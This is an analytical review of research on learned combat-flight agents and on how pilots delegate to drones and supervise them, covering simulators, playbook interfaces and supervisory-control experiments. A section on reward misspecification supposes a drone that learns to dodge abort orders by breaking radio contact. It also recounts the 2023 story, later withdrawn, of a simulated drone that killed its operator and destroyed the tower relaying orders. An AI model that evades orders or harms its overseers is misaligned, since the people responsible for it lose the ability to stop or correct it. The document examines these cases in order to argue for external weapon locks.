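Many air battles now begin with missiles fired at aircraft the pilot can't see. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026), released in August, is an open simulator for such fights. Every 0.4 seconds in the standard scenarios, a learned policy chooses how to change heading, altitude and speed, and whether to fire. Conventional control software, tuned for each type of aircraft, then moves the control surfaces to make those changes.

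The simulator is fast enough to generate a lot of experience. Its faster version runs a one-on-one fight at about 104 times real speed on a desktop processor. In one trial of team training, Sun and Tan ran about 22.5 million steps of 0.4 seconds each, or roughly 104 days of simulated combat.

They also tested whether a policy trained only on the F-16 could command other aircraft. It fought 960 one-on-one engagements in each type of aircraft against a fixed, rule-based opponent. The table shows how often it won when the flight-control software matched the aircraft and when every aircraft used the F-16's settings.

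| Aircraft | Matched controls | F-16 controls |
|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 52.8% | 53.1% |
| F-15 | 47.4% | 24.9% |
| F/A-18 | 22.0% | 1.9% |
| F-22 | 80.1% | 0.0% |
| F-4N | 32.5% | 26.0% |

Across the four unfamiliar aircraft, the policy won 45.5% of fights with matched controls and 13.2% without. Its choice of tactics partly transferred to these aircraft, but only when other software could carry out its commands properly. The high F-22 figure is probably due in part to the aircraft itself, because a rule-based agent tested for comparison also did best in the F-22.

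Sun and Tan had only summary figures from these older runs and did not repeat the training with different random starting points. The simulator's radars and missiles are simplified, and its treatment of electronic warfare, communications, terrain and weather is incomplete. A more basic limit for research on human control is that, in the standard version, the policy decides when to fire but built-in rules choose the target and weapon. Researchers would have to extend the simulator to study how people supervise an agent's choice of targets.

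Agents also have to fight in teams. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, October 2025) describes simulated F-16s and A-4s trained for close-range cannon fights. Each aircraft had separate flying policies for attacking, getting behind the enemy, and escaping. A "commander" policy chose among them using information about the aircraft, its two nearest opponents and its nearest teammate.

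The team trained the commanders in three-against-three battles and then tested them in larger ones. The commanders won 90% of battles with three aircraft a side, 87% with five and 83% with ten. A single policy without the hierarchy won none at any size. However, that policy also wasn't trained against gradually harder opponents, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the hierarchy.

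The opponents were also limited, because they used the same kinds of flying policy but picked among them at random, with a preference for attacking. The result shows that a learned choice of tactics beat a random one. The cannon reached 3.5 kilometres, almost four times as far as AlphaDogfight's, and an aircraft in its firing zone had an 80% chance of being destroyed at each simulation step of a hundredth of a second. Its chance of surviving three such steps was below 1%. Tactics that work under those rules may not work with a weaker gun.

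### Connecting trained agents to people

All of these team results come from constructive simulations. To let people take part, the same group connected its agents to VR-Forces, a simulator that defence organisations use. *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, September 2025) describes this setup, in which people can fly with or against the agents using a joystick or a purpose-built cockpit.

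VR-Forces does not support the group's training method, so the agents learn in a separate simulator first. The two programs then exchange each aircraft's position, direction and speed over a network. The agent's own simulator can calculate its next movement and send VR-Forces the result, or VR-Forces can calculate the movement from the agent's control commands.

That choice could affect an experiment because, if VR-Forces calculates the movement, its aircraft may respond differently from the one the agent trained on. The BVR Sim results show how badly a policy can do when its commands no longer produce the same movements as in training. A person flying beside such an agent might lose trust in it because of a mismatch between two simulators.

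The September paper reports that the agents won 80% of ten-against-ten battles against software opponents. It gives no results with human pilots, and the October paper describes full integration with VR-Forces as unfinished. The link to VR-Forces makes human-in-the-loop experiments with learned agents possible, but it does not yet show how people perform alongside them.

### When the reward leaves out an order

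The researchers behind the VR-Forces link want their agents to support people and stay under human oversight. Their October system rewards agents for destroying enemies, gaining a good position, escaping, saving ammunition and surviving, but not for following orders. This makes no difference in a dogfight without a human commander, but it could matter a great deal if an agent trained in the same way had to obey an operator.

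This is a case of reward misspecification, in which the reward omits or incorrectly represents something the designers care about. DeMay and colleagues warn that reward shaping is prone to encouraging unintended behaviour, and omitting something from the reward can do the same.

Suppose a drone is training to destroy a missile battery. It earns 10 points for destroying the battery, loses 0.1 points for each shot it fires, and loses 5 points if the enemy shoots it down. These values are close to those in the October paper. One shot has an 80% chance of destroying the battery, but if the drone stays to fire, it has a 10% chance of being shot down. Just before the drone fires, the operator orders it to abort.

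The expected reward for firing is 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 − 0.1 × 5, which is 7.4. The reward for turning away is zero. Training will therefore push the policy towards firing, because the order changes nothing in the calculation. (If the order isn't among the agent's observations, the policy can't respond to it at all.)

The obvious remedy is a penalty for firing after an abort order. A penalty of 5 is too small because firing would still be worth 2.4. A penalty of 20 makes firing worth −12.6, so turning away is better.

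The drone's choice depends on whether it can avoid the penalty as well as on the penalty's size. Suppose the penalty applies only if the order reaches the drone, and flying behind a ridge blocks the radio but loses 1 point for the extra time. If the drone flies there before the order arrives, firing is worth 6.4. A penalty of 20, or 2,000, makes no difference because the drone never incurs it. If training includes enough flights behind the ridge, the agent can learn to prefer them, even though nobody intended it to avoid orders.

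Designers could close that loophole by penalising loss of contact, but they might miss another. It is more dependable to enforce management by consent with a lock outside the learned policy, which blocks the weapon until a person approves. If the radio link is lost, the weapon stays locked, whatever the agent has learned.

### The "rogue drone simulation" of 2023

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that was training to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator making the final decision. The drone earned points for destroying sites, but the operator sometimes told it not to. In Hamilton's account, it killed the operator. After further training penalised that, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to send orders.

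News outlets around the world reported that this had happened in a test. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then told the Society that he had misspoken, and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run the experiment and wouldn't need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

The story illustrates reward misspecification, and the ridge example shows that its reasoning is sound under the right assumptions. But the story has no training run, reward function or data to examine, so it is not evidence that any drone, real or simulated, has behaved this way.

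How plausible the outcome is depends on those assumptions. The simulation would have to include the operator and the tower as destructible targets. The agent would have to be able to aim at them and attack them often enough in training to learn that doing so earned more points. AlphaDogfight had no operator to attack, and in the standard version of BVR Sim the learned policy can't choose its own target.

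The story also depends on how the drone gets permission to fire. Killing the operator helps the drone only if it may attack unless someone stops it, an arrangement called management by exception. If the weapon stays locked until the operator approves, killing the operator removes the only person who can unlock it.

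## How does a pilot delegate tasks to the aircraft?

An agent may follow an order exactly and still do the wrong thing because the order left out something the pilot took for granted. The pilot therefore has to decide how much to spell out, and every extra instruction takes time.

Much of the theory comes from Christopher Miller, of Smart Information Flow Technologies, and Raja Parasuraman, of George Mason University. In *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation* (2007), they argued that people rarely supervise automation as flexibly as they supervise one another. A squadron commander, for example, can give an experienced pilot one sentence of instructions and a new pilot a page. They expected that letting people choose how much detail to give automation would improve situation awareness, balance workload and raise overall performance.

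### What the pilot hands over

*Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) defines delegation as giving a subordinate responsibility for a task, with some authority to decide how to do it and some authority over the resources it needs. A pilot can therefore delegate more by giving the agent a broader task ("photograph this airfield" instead of a list of waypoints), more resources (four drones instead of one), or more authority to act without asking.

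Miller adapts the ten-level scale of automation into seven levels of authority, from full to none. Management by exception becomes "override" authority, and management by consent becomes "approval". The "monitor" level, at which the pilot makes the plan and the agent only comments on it, has no counterpart on the older scale.

The pilot can give the agent a different level of authority for each part of a task, and also has to set limits on resources. If the agent needs approval for attacks but has full authority over four drones, it could send all four to look for the launcher, including one that was protecting the pilot.

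According to Miller's *Delegation Architectures*, the supervisor, here the pilot, stays responsible for the outcome of a delegated task and has to know what the subordinate can and can't do. The two also need a shared vocabulary. Without one, a short order such as "suppress the air defences" is dangerous, because the pilot may mean jamming radars while the agent takes it to mean bombing them.

### One order in five forms

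Miller distinguishes five ways to instruct a subordinate. In the table, a pilot uses each to send a drone to find and strike a mobile missile launcher in a valley. The orders are invented, and the right-hand column paraphrases the duties Miller assigns to the subordinate.

| Method | The pilot's order | The agent's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "I want the launcher in the valley found and destroyed by 14:00." | Achieve this by any available means, or report that it can't |
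| Full or partial plan | "Fly up the valley, photograph the three bridges, attack the launcher if it is at one of them, and return along the coast." | Follow the steps whatever the outcome, or report that it can't |
| Negative constraint | "While you find and attack the launcher, stay south of the river and drop nothing within 500 metres of the village." | Avoid these things if possible, and report if it can't |
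| Positive constraint | "Find and attack the launcher, but photograph it from two directions first, and use the smallest bomb." | Do these things if possible, and report if it can't |
| Priorities, or policy | "Finding the launcher matters most, then getting the drone back, then destroying the launcher." | Make the choices that best serve these priorities |

Delegating by goal and delegating by plan can fail in different ways. If the launcher has moved to a farm two kilometres from the nearest bridge, an agent given only the plan follows it, photographs three empty bridges and flies home without finding the launcher. An agent given only the goal keeps looking and may attack the launcher beside the farmhouse. In practice, a pilot would combine methods, for example by giving a goal and several constraints.

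Many constraints can reasonably include "if possible", since a drone that is low on fuel may have to cross the river. That condition is too weak for a ban on attacking without approval. A lock outside the agent's control would enforce the ban more dependably, as in the earlier abort order example.

A policy is the hardest of the five to write well, because the pilot has to specify how much more one thing matters than another. Suppose the drone has found the launcher, and the pilot's policy gives 4 points for destroying it and 6 for bringing the drone home. An attack has an 80% chance of success, so it is worth 3.2 points before subtracting the risk to the drone. If attacking adds a 50% chance of losing the drone, the expected loss is 3 points and the agent proposes to attack. At 60%, the expected loss is 3.6 points and it turns back. A pilot who chose the numbers before take-off may not have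 expected such a small difference in risk to change the decision.

The duties Miller assigns to a drone following a policy don't include reporting failure, perhaps because a policy sets no fixed outcome that the drone could fail to reach. The drone could make good choices for hours without finding the launcher, and a pilot who wants to be told so has to request that report separately.

The policy system that Miller describes allocated radio bandwidth on a battlefield and did not control drones. It also had to reconcile commanders who disagreed. In one example, a junior commander rates a request's importance at 0.9, the next commander up overrides that with 0.5, and the most senior commander rates it 0.7 and averages this with the 0.5 to get 0.6. A drone that serves both a pilot and a distant headquarters would need similar rules about whose priorities count.

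### Calling and amending a play

Playbook is an interface that Miller and his colleagues modeled on a sports team's playbook. A quarterback can call a complicated move with a couple of words because every player has already learned it. Likewise, a play for a drone is a named task that the pilot and the software both break down into the same steps.

Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002), in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*, described a prototype for planning combat drone missions on the ground. It worked as follows:

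1. The operator chooses one of three plays: interdiction, airfield denial, or suppressing enemy air defences.
2. For airfield denial, the operator marks four places on a map: the target, the home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point.
3. The operator picks the aircraft or leaves the choice to the planning software.
4. The operator can press "Finish Plan" at this stage, and the software fills in the rest. An operator with more time can open a step such as the flight to the target and choose whether the drones fly in formation or spread out.
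5. The software checks whether the plan is possible. If the target is too far away for the aircraft's fuel, it tells the operator.
6. The operator can withdraw a choice, pick another and have the software complete the plan again.
7. Once the operator accepts the plan, separate software carries it out and makes small adjustments during the flight.

Miller and colleagues say that as few as five selections can produce a workable plan for several aircraft, which matches the choice of play plus the four places. They also explain that nobody should plan everything in advance, because an order to set a drone's flaps to 3.17 degrees at an exact fraction of a second, for example, would be out of date long before take-off.

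In flight, a pilot would have less time and might just say "reconnoitre" and name an area. The drone could then choose any path and speed. This saves time but gives the pilot less control over the details, which matters if a possible path crosses a neutral country.

Amending a play in flight is harder than amending a plan on the ground because part of the task may already be complete. In Miller's example, a drone is already circling when it receives an airfield-denial play. The play normally starts with take-off, so the software has to detect that it can skip that step. Miller listed this as an unsolved problem for real-time use. His team had also not yet rigorously tested whether the prototypes improved people's performance.

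### RoboFlag and the NASA study

RoboFlag is a simulated game in which two teams of robots try to capture each other's flag. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments and a computational analysis that used the game. Participants supervised up to eight robots against as many opponents. They used a simple version of Playbook to call plays, steer the robots by setting waypoints, or do both.

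Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that the flexible interface improved performance. This supports the idea that people benefit from having plays as well as direct control. The result is weaker evidence about combat drones because the study used a game of capture the flag, which has no real equivalent of attacking the wrong vehicle.

Plays may also change how often operators switch between tasks. *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control* (Fern, Draper and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2008 study in which switching between sources of information disrupted operators' performance, and a 2007 argument that these switches become the main bottleneck as drones need less steering. A play that sets up a drone's route and camera together might make switching to it less disruptive, because the operator has less to do on returning to that drone.

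Fern and colleagues tested this type of automation in a NASA study with six pairs of men aged 19 to 25. All of them played video games at least ten hours a week, and none had military, piloting or drone experience. Each pair shared three or five simulated drones. One person watched a building exit in a city and the other watched a suburban road.

The participants had to mark civilian vehicles, track military ones and answer text messages. If a gun appeared on a military vehicle, they had to confirm it with a second drone's camera and then attack. A correct attack earned 50 points, and an attack on any other vehicle lost 100. Each person flew eight-minute missions in three conditions:

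- **Manual:** they controlled every route and camera themselves.
- **Sensor tools:** they also had aids such as linked cameras and lines showing where each camera pointed.
- **Playbook:** they could call plays to watch a place, search a road or prepare an attack.

| Average result | Manual | Sensor tools | Playbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 61.6% | 47.5% | 66.2% |
| Armed vehicles correctly attacked | 56.2% | 32.3% | 60.4% |
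| Time to attack in the city | 64.5 s | 32.2 s | 33.1 s |
| Civilian vehicles correctly marked | 58.3% | 59.6% | 66.2% |
| Messages answered | 64.4% | 54.4% | 54.8% |
| Time to answer a message | 28.4 s | 32.1 s | 23.6 s |

Fern and colleagues report that Playbook performed better overall than manual control, but neither its overall score nor its accuracy in attacking armed vehicles was significantly different. Playbook's clear advantages were faster attacks in the city, more accurate marking of civilian vehicles and faster replies to messages. Attack times on the road and workload ratings did not differ significantly.

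Although Playbook took over some of the flying, participants who used it answered fewer messages than those with manual control. Fern and colleagues suggest that the aids may have focused participants' attention too narrowly on the cameras, although more practice might have fixed this.

The plays also fitted the experiment unusually well, since each matched one of the participants' jobs. Fern and colleagues warn that a small set of plays may help less when tasks change often. The attack play pointed the cameras and readied the laser and weapon, but the participant still had to fire, so the study did not test what happens when people delegate firing.

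### Eight German pilots and a planner agent

Researchers at the Bundeswehr University Munich tested a different form of delegation with professional aircrew. In their earlier trials, a pilot gave a whole mission to a team of drones whose agents divided the work among themselves. Pilots had less situation awareness and control, and they became complacent. The researchers then moved the planning to a single "planner agent" aboard the pilot's aircraft, which shows the pilot one plan for the whole team.

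*Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation* (Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte, 2021) tested this agent with eight German Air Force pilots. Four had last flown in the Eurofighter and four in the Tornado, one of them as a weapon systems officer. They had 480 to 3,500 hours of flying experience. In a fast-jet simulator, they commanded a small team of combat drones while automation did much of the flying of their own jet.

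The pilot selected a target on a map, chose an action and adjusted its settings. The pilot then placed the task on a timeline with a row for each aircraft, and could delegate at several levels:

- **Team:** the agent chose the aircraft and the place in the schedule.
- **Vehicle:** the pilot chose the aircraft, and the agent found the best place in its schedule.
- **Position:** the pilot chose the aircraft and where the task came in its list.
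- **Time:** the pilot also fixed the start time.

The pilot could also give a "team task", such as a complex attack, and let the agent split it into jobs for individual aircraft.

Each pilot flew two missions with the planner agent and two with manual planning. The missions included reconnaissance, attacks, damage checks and surface-to-air missile sites that appeared without warning. The two methods differed most when tasks depended on one another. For example, adding a photo run to one drone's schedule would delay that drone's next attack and another drone's check of the damage. The agent rescheduled the later tasks automatically, while pilots planning manually had to do it themselves.

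Delegating a task took 0.9 seconds less on average with the agent (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 1.62 seconds). The time saving was also statistically significant for dependent tasks alone. When a situation needed several aircraft, assigning one team task was 9.5 seconds faster on average than assigning each aircraft its own task.

Pilots made three planning errors without the agent and two with it. They took about 180 seconds on average to find and correct an error when planning by hand, and about 20 seconds with the agent, which pointed out the conflict. Heilemann and colleagues had predicted that pilots would catch errors faster when planning by hand.

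When assigning a job to a single vehicle, the pilots strongly preferred to choose both the aircraft and the job's place in its list rather than leave these choices to the agent. But they used team tasks in 81% of the complex situations. The agent split these team tasks into 105 jobs. Three pilots moved a total of nine jobs to another aircraft, all of which the agent had given to the pilot's own fighter.

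### How far the German results can be trusted

The 0.9-second gain is small compared with the variation between individual delegations. If the times followed a normal distribution, a randomly chosen delegation with the agent would be faster than one without it about 58% of the time. Heilemann and colleagues excluded delegations that took more than 20 seconds (30 seconds for dependent tasks) before calculating the average. Far more of the delegations over 20 seconds were planned manually than with the agent, so the exclusions probably make the agent's average advantage look smaller than it was.

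The deleted slow cases may also have mattered most. A pilot can usually spare an extra second, but not half a minute to rearrange a schedule when a missile battery has just appeared. Keeping these cases in the analysis, and reporting how often they occurred in each condition, would better show the agent's value.

The statistical test also treats the delegations as independent. Its figures imply that it compared 417 of them, but they came from only eight people, about 52 each. If the agent sped up some pilots and slowed down others, the test would overstate the strength of the evidence about pilots in general. The paper doesn't report how many of the eight were faster with the agent. A simple test that counts only this would be significant at the usual 5% level only if all eight were faster, since seven out of eight gives a p-value of about 7%.

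There were only five errors, so one slow correction could account for most of the difference between the averages of 180 and 20 seconds. For example, errors that took 60, 60 and 420 seconds to correct would average 180. Heilemann and colleagues rightly did not run a significance test on these times. An immediate warning plausibly helps pilots find a conflict. However, Heilemann and colleagues also claim that the agent reduces the potential for errors, and the difference between three errors and two is too small to show that it prevents them.

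The 9.5-second saving is larger and easier to explain, because one order replaces several. But pilots chose when to use a team task, and they may have used it more often in situations that were easier to plan, which would exaggerate the saving. They also lost some of the saved time whenever they moved a job afterwards.

Heilemann and colleagues interpret the nine moved jobs as evidence that pilots can spot and correct the agent's bad decisions. But these jobs were unusually easy to spot, because each was assigned to the pilot personally. The pilots moved them because they didn't want to do them, which doesn't mean the agent's plan was wrong. The experimenters didn't plant any bad assignments among the other 96 jobs, so the experiment can't show whether the pilots would have noticed one. Heilemann and colleagues recommend that future studies include failures by the planner agent and the drones.

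The team then tested the whole system in more realistic missions, from take-off to landing. Each pilot flew six missions at three levels of difficulty, with different mixes of drones and swarms. Every pilot could operate the system and deal with the main targets. Pilots used the autopilot more than 70% of the time, and none reported feeling overwhelmed. Commanding a swarm took about as much effort as working without one, because the pilot gave orders to the swarm as a single unit.

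The pilots flew no comparison missions without the agent, so the results show that they could use it but not that it improved their performance. Heilemann and colleagues also take the absence of overload as support for the hypothesis that the design keeps people in the decision-making process. This support is weak because a pilot who approves everything without reading it may feel no strain. The pilots said they trusted the drones and monitored them very little, which could be a sign of good design or of complacency.

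Heilemann and colleagues reported that delegation may take too long in urgent situations, so the agent may have to help create the plan without waiting for an order. This limitation matters for combat. Germany's defence ministry funded the work, and the researchers disclosed a pending patent on a method for controlling several vehicles.

### When an order is unclear, conflicting or out of date

An agent can spot some unclear orders by checking for missing parts. In *Meaningful guidance of unmanned aerial vehicles in dynamic environments*, Dudek and Schulte divide a task into an action, a target, criteria for success, and constraints. The order "Deal with the launcher" gives a target but no clear action, since the pilot could want the launcher photographed, jammed or destroyed. The agent should ask which the pilot means, or offer the options that its weapons and sensors allow.

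An agent can misunderstand a command even when no information seems to be missing. If the pilot says "the northern bridge" and there are two bridges north of the river, the agent may pick one without detecting a problem. Dudek and Schulte suggest that the agent describe its intended actions before it starts. A message such as "photograph bridge 2, then request approval to attack" gives the pilot a chance to notice the mistake, if there is time to read it.

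Orders can also conflict. A pilot might tell a drone to photograph a bridge at 13:50 when it is due to escort another aircraft at 13:52, 80 kilometres away. A planner agent can detect this conflict by comparing travel times, but it can't detect a conflict with a rule that nobody has entered. Heilemann and colleagues note that a pilot has to correct or add such rules by hand, so a plan may be unsafe even if the agent gives no warning.

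*Dynamic Robot Autonomy*, a study of mixed teams of people and robots, describes three ways a robot can respond to a command that would harm the mission. The robot can warn the leader, follow its own plan or simply comply. In an attack, a drone that followed its own plan would be using authority the pilot never granted, and one that complied without a warning would withhold information the pilot needs. A warning is the best of the three, but the drone keeps flying while it waits for an answer, so the pilot should decide in advance what the drone does during the wait, such as circling south of the river with its weapons locked.

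An order can also become outdated after a drone has accepted it. Suppose a pilot schedules an attack on a parked launcher for 13:50, but the launcher leaves at 13:40 and a bus stops in the same place. An agent that follows the plan literally will still attack there. According to Miller, a real-time system should keep checking whether its plan can still achieve the pilot's aim, and report when something such as an equipment failure, a headwind or enemy action makes that unlikely. Here, the agent can notice the change only if it looks again before attacking and its sensors can tell a bus from a launcher. The pilot could require that second look and set a time at which permission to attack expires.

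Dudek and Schulte list other reports an agent could make. During a task, it could show what it is doing and why, and tell the pilot when its forecast of success changes. Afterwards, it should report whether the task succeeded and could list the resources it used. They planned to study how these possible measures affect mission performance and situation awareness.

Reporting a change is not always enough, because pilots may miss the report. In the NASA study, participants left almost half their messages unanswered when they used Playbook. If a pilot misses a report, a drone with override authority could still attack the bus. The drone should therefore suspend an attack automatically when a change could make the attack unlawful or pointless, and message the pilot to request a new decision.

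## What happens when automation takes over more of the attack?

A drone that attacks on a schedule will hit the wrong target if the schedule changes and nobody stops it. In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues used MAUVE, a simulation in which one operator supervises four armed drones, to test how well people prevent such mistakes. At the highest level of automation, the drones armed and fired by themselves after giving the operator up to 30 seconds' warning.

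### How the MAUVE experiment worked

The drones' mission was to destroy enemy air defences. They flew themselves along planned routes to 19 targets, each with a 20-second window for firing. A drone that reached its target circled there until it fired or the operator moved it on. Participants also had to keep the drones away from threats, check the damage after some strikes, and answer questions from a simulated commander. A session took 30 minutes and ran about four times faster than a real mission.

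Each participant flew one session with 7 events that required replanning and one with 13. For example, a new target might appear, or a drone might break down and have to go home. Some messages cancelled a planned attack, and the operator then had to make sure the drone didn't carry it out.

Ten men and two women took part, with an average age of 26. Nine were Air Force officers or members of an officer training programme, and nine had flown aircraft, for about 120 hours on average. None had operated a military drone. They trained for 90 to 120 minutes, and the researchers then tested three people at each of four levels of automation:

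| Level (Sheridan and Verplank's number) | What the operator saw | Who armed and fired |
|---|---|---|
| Manual (1) | A text table of targets and times | The operator |
| Timeline (2) | The same information as a coloured timeline, up to 15 minutes ahead | The operator |
| Advice (4) | The timeline, with busy periods highlighted and suggestions for delaying attacks | The operator |
| Automatic firing (6) | The timeline, with a countdown and a veto button before each action | The software, unless the operator stopped it |

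The drones flew themselves at every level, including the "manual" one. The first three levels differ only in how the software helps with the schedule, and only automatic firing changes who carries out the attack. Comparing automatic firing with the plain timeline is the fairest test of that change, because both groups worked from the same display.

### Three ways a drone can be kept waiting

Mitchell and colleagues timed how long the drones went without attention they needed. They divided this wait time into three kinds:

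- **Interaction wait time:** the drone waits while the operator works on its problem.
- **Queue wait time:** the drone waits while the operator finishes with another drone.
- **Wait time from loss of situation awareness:** the drone waits because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help.

Suppose two drones enter a missile battery's range at once. The operator spends 20 seconds rerouting drone A, then 15 seconds rerouting drone B. Drone A has 20 seconds of interaction wait time, while drone B has 20 seconds of queue wait time and 15 seconds of interaction wait time. A third drone, C, has been circling a cancelled target for three minutes because the operator missed a message, which adds 180 seconds of wait time from loss of situation awareness.

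These times add up to 235 seconds, but the researchers' measure of total system wait time counts overlapping periods only once. If all three problems began together, the total would be 180 seconds. The researchers also added wait times to the fan-out formula, which estimates how many vehicles one person can control.

In the experiment, at least one drone was waiting for an average of 346 seconds per session, almost a fifth of the mission. Loss of situation awareness caused most of the waiting. The interaction shares in the table are what remains after subtracting the other two.

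| Share of wait time | 7 events | 13 events |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of situation awareness | 63% | 72% |
| Interaction | 32% | 17% |
| Queue | 5% | 11% |

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that better automation can shorten the queue and the interactions, but that operators will always miss some things. This is plausible, though they probably overestimate the share of delays caused by loss of situation awareness. They put a delay in that category whenever it didn't fit the other two, so the category could include cases in which the operator saw a problem and decided to leave it.

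Some operators gave up on individual drones. One became confused about a drone's route and left it circling for more than seven minutes, so it missed its last three targets. That operator kept two other drones on plan. Another overloaded operator tried to manage all four drones at once and did badly with all of them, then improved sharply after abandoning one.

Wait time from loss of situation awareness also had a very strong negative correlation with the mission score (−0.89). Part of this correlation is built in, because a missed target both lowered the score and added a fixed 30 seconds of wait time.

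### Automatic firing scored well but did not prevent wrongful strikes

The mission score ran from 0 to 1,000, and participants averaged 734. In the sessions with 13 events, the automatic-firing group scored significantly higher than the advice group (p = 0.032), but not significantly higher than the manual or timeline groups. In the sessions with 7 events, none of the groups differed significantly.

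Automatic firing also had the lowest total wait time. This is partly to be expected, since it removes the risk that an operator will forget to press the fire button when a drone arrives on time.

The evidence that automatic firing improved situation awareness is weaker. The researchers asked participants 12 questions about the mission in each session, but the answers did not match ratings based on what the experimenters observed. They dropped the answers and kept the ratings, which depended on results such as how many targets the operator missed and how long drones circled without purpose. The automatic-firing group could get a better rating because the software fired on time, even if the operators understood no more about the mission.

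Automatic firing also didn't clearly free up people's attention. On average, participants who used it took as long to answer the commander's questions as those at the manual level, and longer than those with the timeline or advice. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that these participants had to work harder to keep track of actions they weren't carrying out themselves.

The most serious errors were attacks on targets that a message had removed from the mission. The report's summary calls these targets "friendly", but the results chapter includes any cancelled target. Participants made one such error in the sessions with 7 events and seven in those with 13. Each 7-event session was designed to offer two chances for the error and each 13-event session three, so the rate rose from about 4% to 19%.

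The manual group made the most of these strikes. The summary's claim that automatic firing led to more of them is true only in comparison with the timeline and advice groups. With so few errors, the differences between levels were far from statistically significant (p = 0.88), and one participant's bad session could have changed the order. The direct comparison with the timeline suggests that automatic firing is riskier, but it is based on only six people.

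The same wrongful strike could happen in two ways. At the manual level, an operator had to press the button for an attack that a message had cancelled. Mitchell and colleagues think these operators were busy and had fallen into a routine of scanning the displays and firing. With automatic firing, the attack went ahead unless the operator vetoed it. The researchers count both as errors of commission, meaning wrong actions, but an operator who fails to veto an attack has made an error of omission.

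Participants also usually stopped attacks without using the veto button. In the automatic-firing sessions, they correctly cancelled arming or firing 13 times, but used the button for only five of these. The other eight times, they removed the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps. A test that counted only vetoes would have missed most of the successful interventions.

### Why advice made things worse

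The advice group had the lowest scores and the longest wait times. This surprised the researchers because earlier studies had found that people often do best when they share decisions with a computer.

Their explanation focuses on a button that let participants request a later attack time. The software highlighted times when several drones would need attention at once and suggested attacks to delay. Participants then tried to fix the whole schedule, including problems many minutes away, and neglected drones that needed help immediately. Delaying one attack could also make the same drone late for its next target, and a suggestion that solved one conflict sometimes created another.

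The chance that headquarters would approve a delay depended on how early the operator asked:

P = 1 − e^(−t/450)

P is the probability of approval and t is the number of seconds left before the deadline. A request made five minutes before the deadline had a 49% chance of approval, and one made 30 seconds before had a 6% chance. Participants knew asking earlier was better, but they didn't know the formula.

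Operators had to wait five seconds for an answer to each request for a delay before they could make another. Participants often kept asking until the last moment. An operator who started 30 seconds before the deadline could make six requests, which together would have about a 21% chance of success. The operator would have spent half a minute on a target that was probably lost, while the other three drones went unattended.

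The timeline group saw the same schedule without the highlighting and asked for fewer delays, which supports the researchers' explanation. But the advice group had only three people, and the number of requests in a session ranged from 1 to 41, so one person who made many requests could have had a large effect. The difference in requests between the advice group and the others was also not quite statistically significant (p = 0.065).

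The result also doesn't show that advice in general is harmful. Mitchell and colleagues note that their software could highlight any number of busy periods and never showed how uncertain its predictions were. A version that flagged only the next two minutes might have helped, but this experiment can't show whether it would have, because the highlighting and the suggestions always appeared together.

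### The Florida Tech study

A larger experiment, reported in *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022), shows more clearly how people correct an agent's mistakes. Participants at Florida Tech worked with four simulated surveillance drones that looked for soldiers along several roads. Each soldier had to be labelled friendly, enemy or neutral. At the end of each five-minute mission, the participant chose a road without enemies for a supply convoy.

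The analysis covered 41 people, more than half of whom had never used a drone. Each flew four missions, one at each level, in an order that varied between participants. This design needs fewer people than MAUVE's because it compares each person with themselves.

The drones always detected soldiers and photographed them. What changed was how much they did next:

- **Manual:** the participant chose every label.
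- **Advice:** the agent suggested a label, but the participant still had to select one.
- **Consent:** the agent selected a label, and the participant confirmed or changed it.
- **Veto:** the agent selected and confirmed the label, and the participant could change it afterwards.

The "veto" level corresponds to level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, not level 6 (management by exception), because the agent confirmed the label before the participant saw it.

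| Result | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Stress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| People who chose a wrong road | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Participants identified significantly more targets with consent or veto than with manual control or advice. They also reported less stress and a lower workload. Consent and veto did not differ significantly on any of these measures.

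The difference appeared when the agents were wrong. In each mission, they missed two targets and, at every level except manual, where they didn't label anything, mislabeled two others. At the veto level, participants left the most wrong labels uncorrected and found the fewest missed targets. Rebensky and colleagues conclude that consent offered the best balance, because it reduced the work while still making people look at each decision.

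People added little to the agents' results, though this is hard to see from the percentages of correct targets. The agents found 24 of 26 targets and labelled 22 correctly. If the score covers all 26, a participant who did nothing at the veto level would have scored about 85%, slightly better than the average person working manually. The actual average was 88.5%, or 23 targets, so people improved the result by about one target when there were four errors to fix.

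The results for choosing a road are less convincing, because there were only seven wrong choices in 164 missions. Even the largest gap between two levels, four wrong choices against none, would arise by chance about one time in eight if the levels were equally good. Rebensky and colleagues nonetheless take the results as a sign that advice and consent kept people involved enough to make good decisions.

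The researchers also excluded six people whose trust ratings or number of manually taken photographs were far from the average. This made the results less variable, but it removed some of the behaviour that matters most for detecting mistakes, since people who take many photographs may be checking the agents closely and people who trust the agents completely may not be checking at all. The missions also lasted only five minutes, which may be too short for people to become as inattentive as they would on a long patrol.

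### Where the two experiments agree

In both experiments, people got good overall results when software took over a routine step, but that didn't mean they caught the software's mistakes. The Florida Tech study provides much better evidence about missed mistakes, because every participant encountered planted errors. In MAUVE, the software followed an outdated plan rather than misidentifying anything, and the operator had to pass on the correction.

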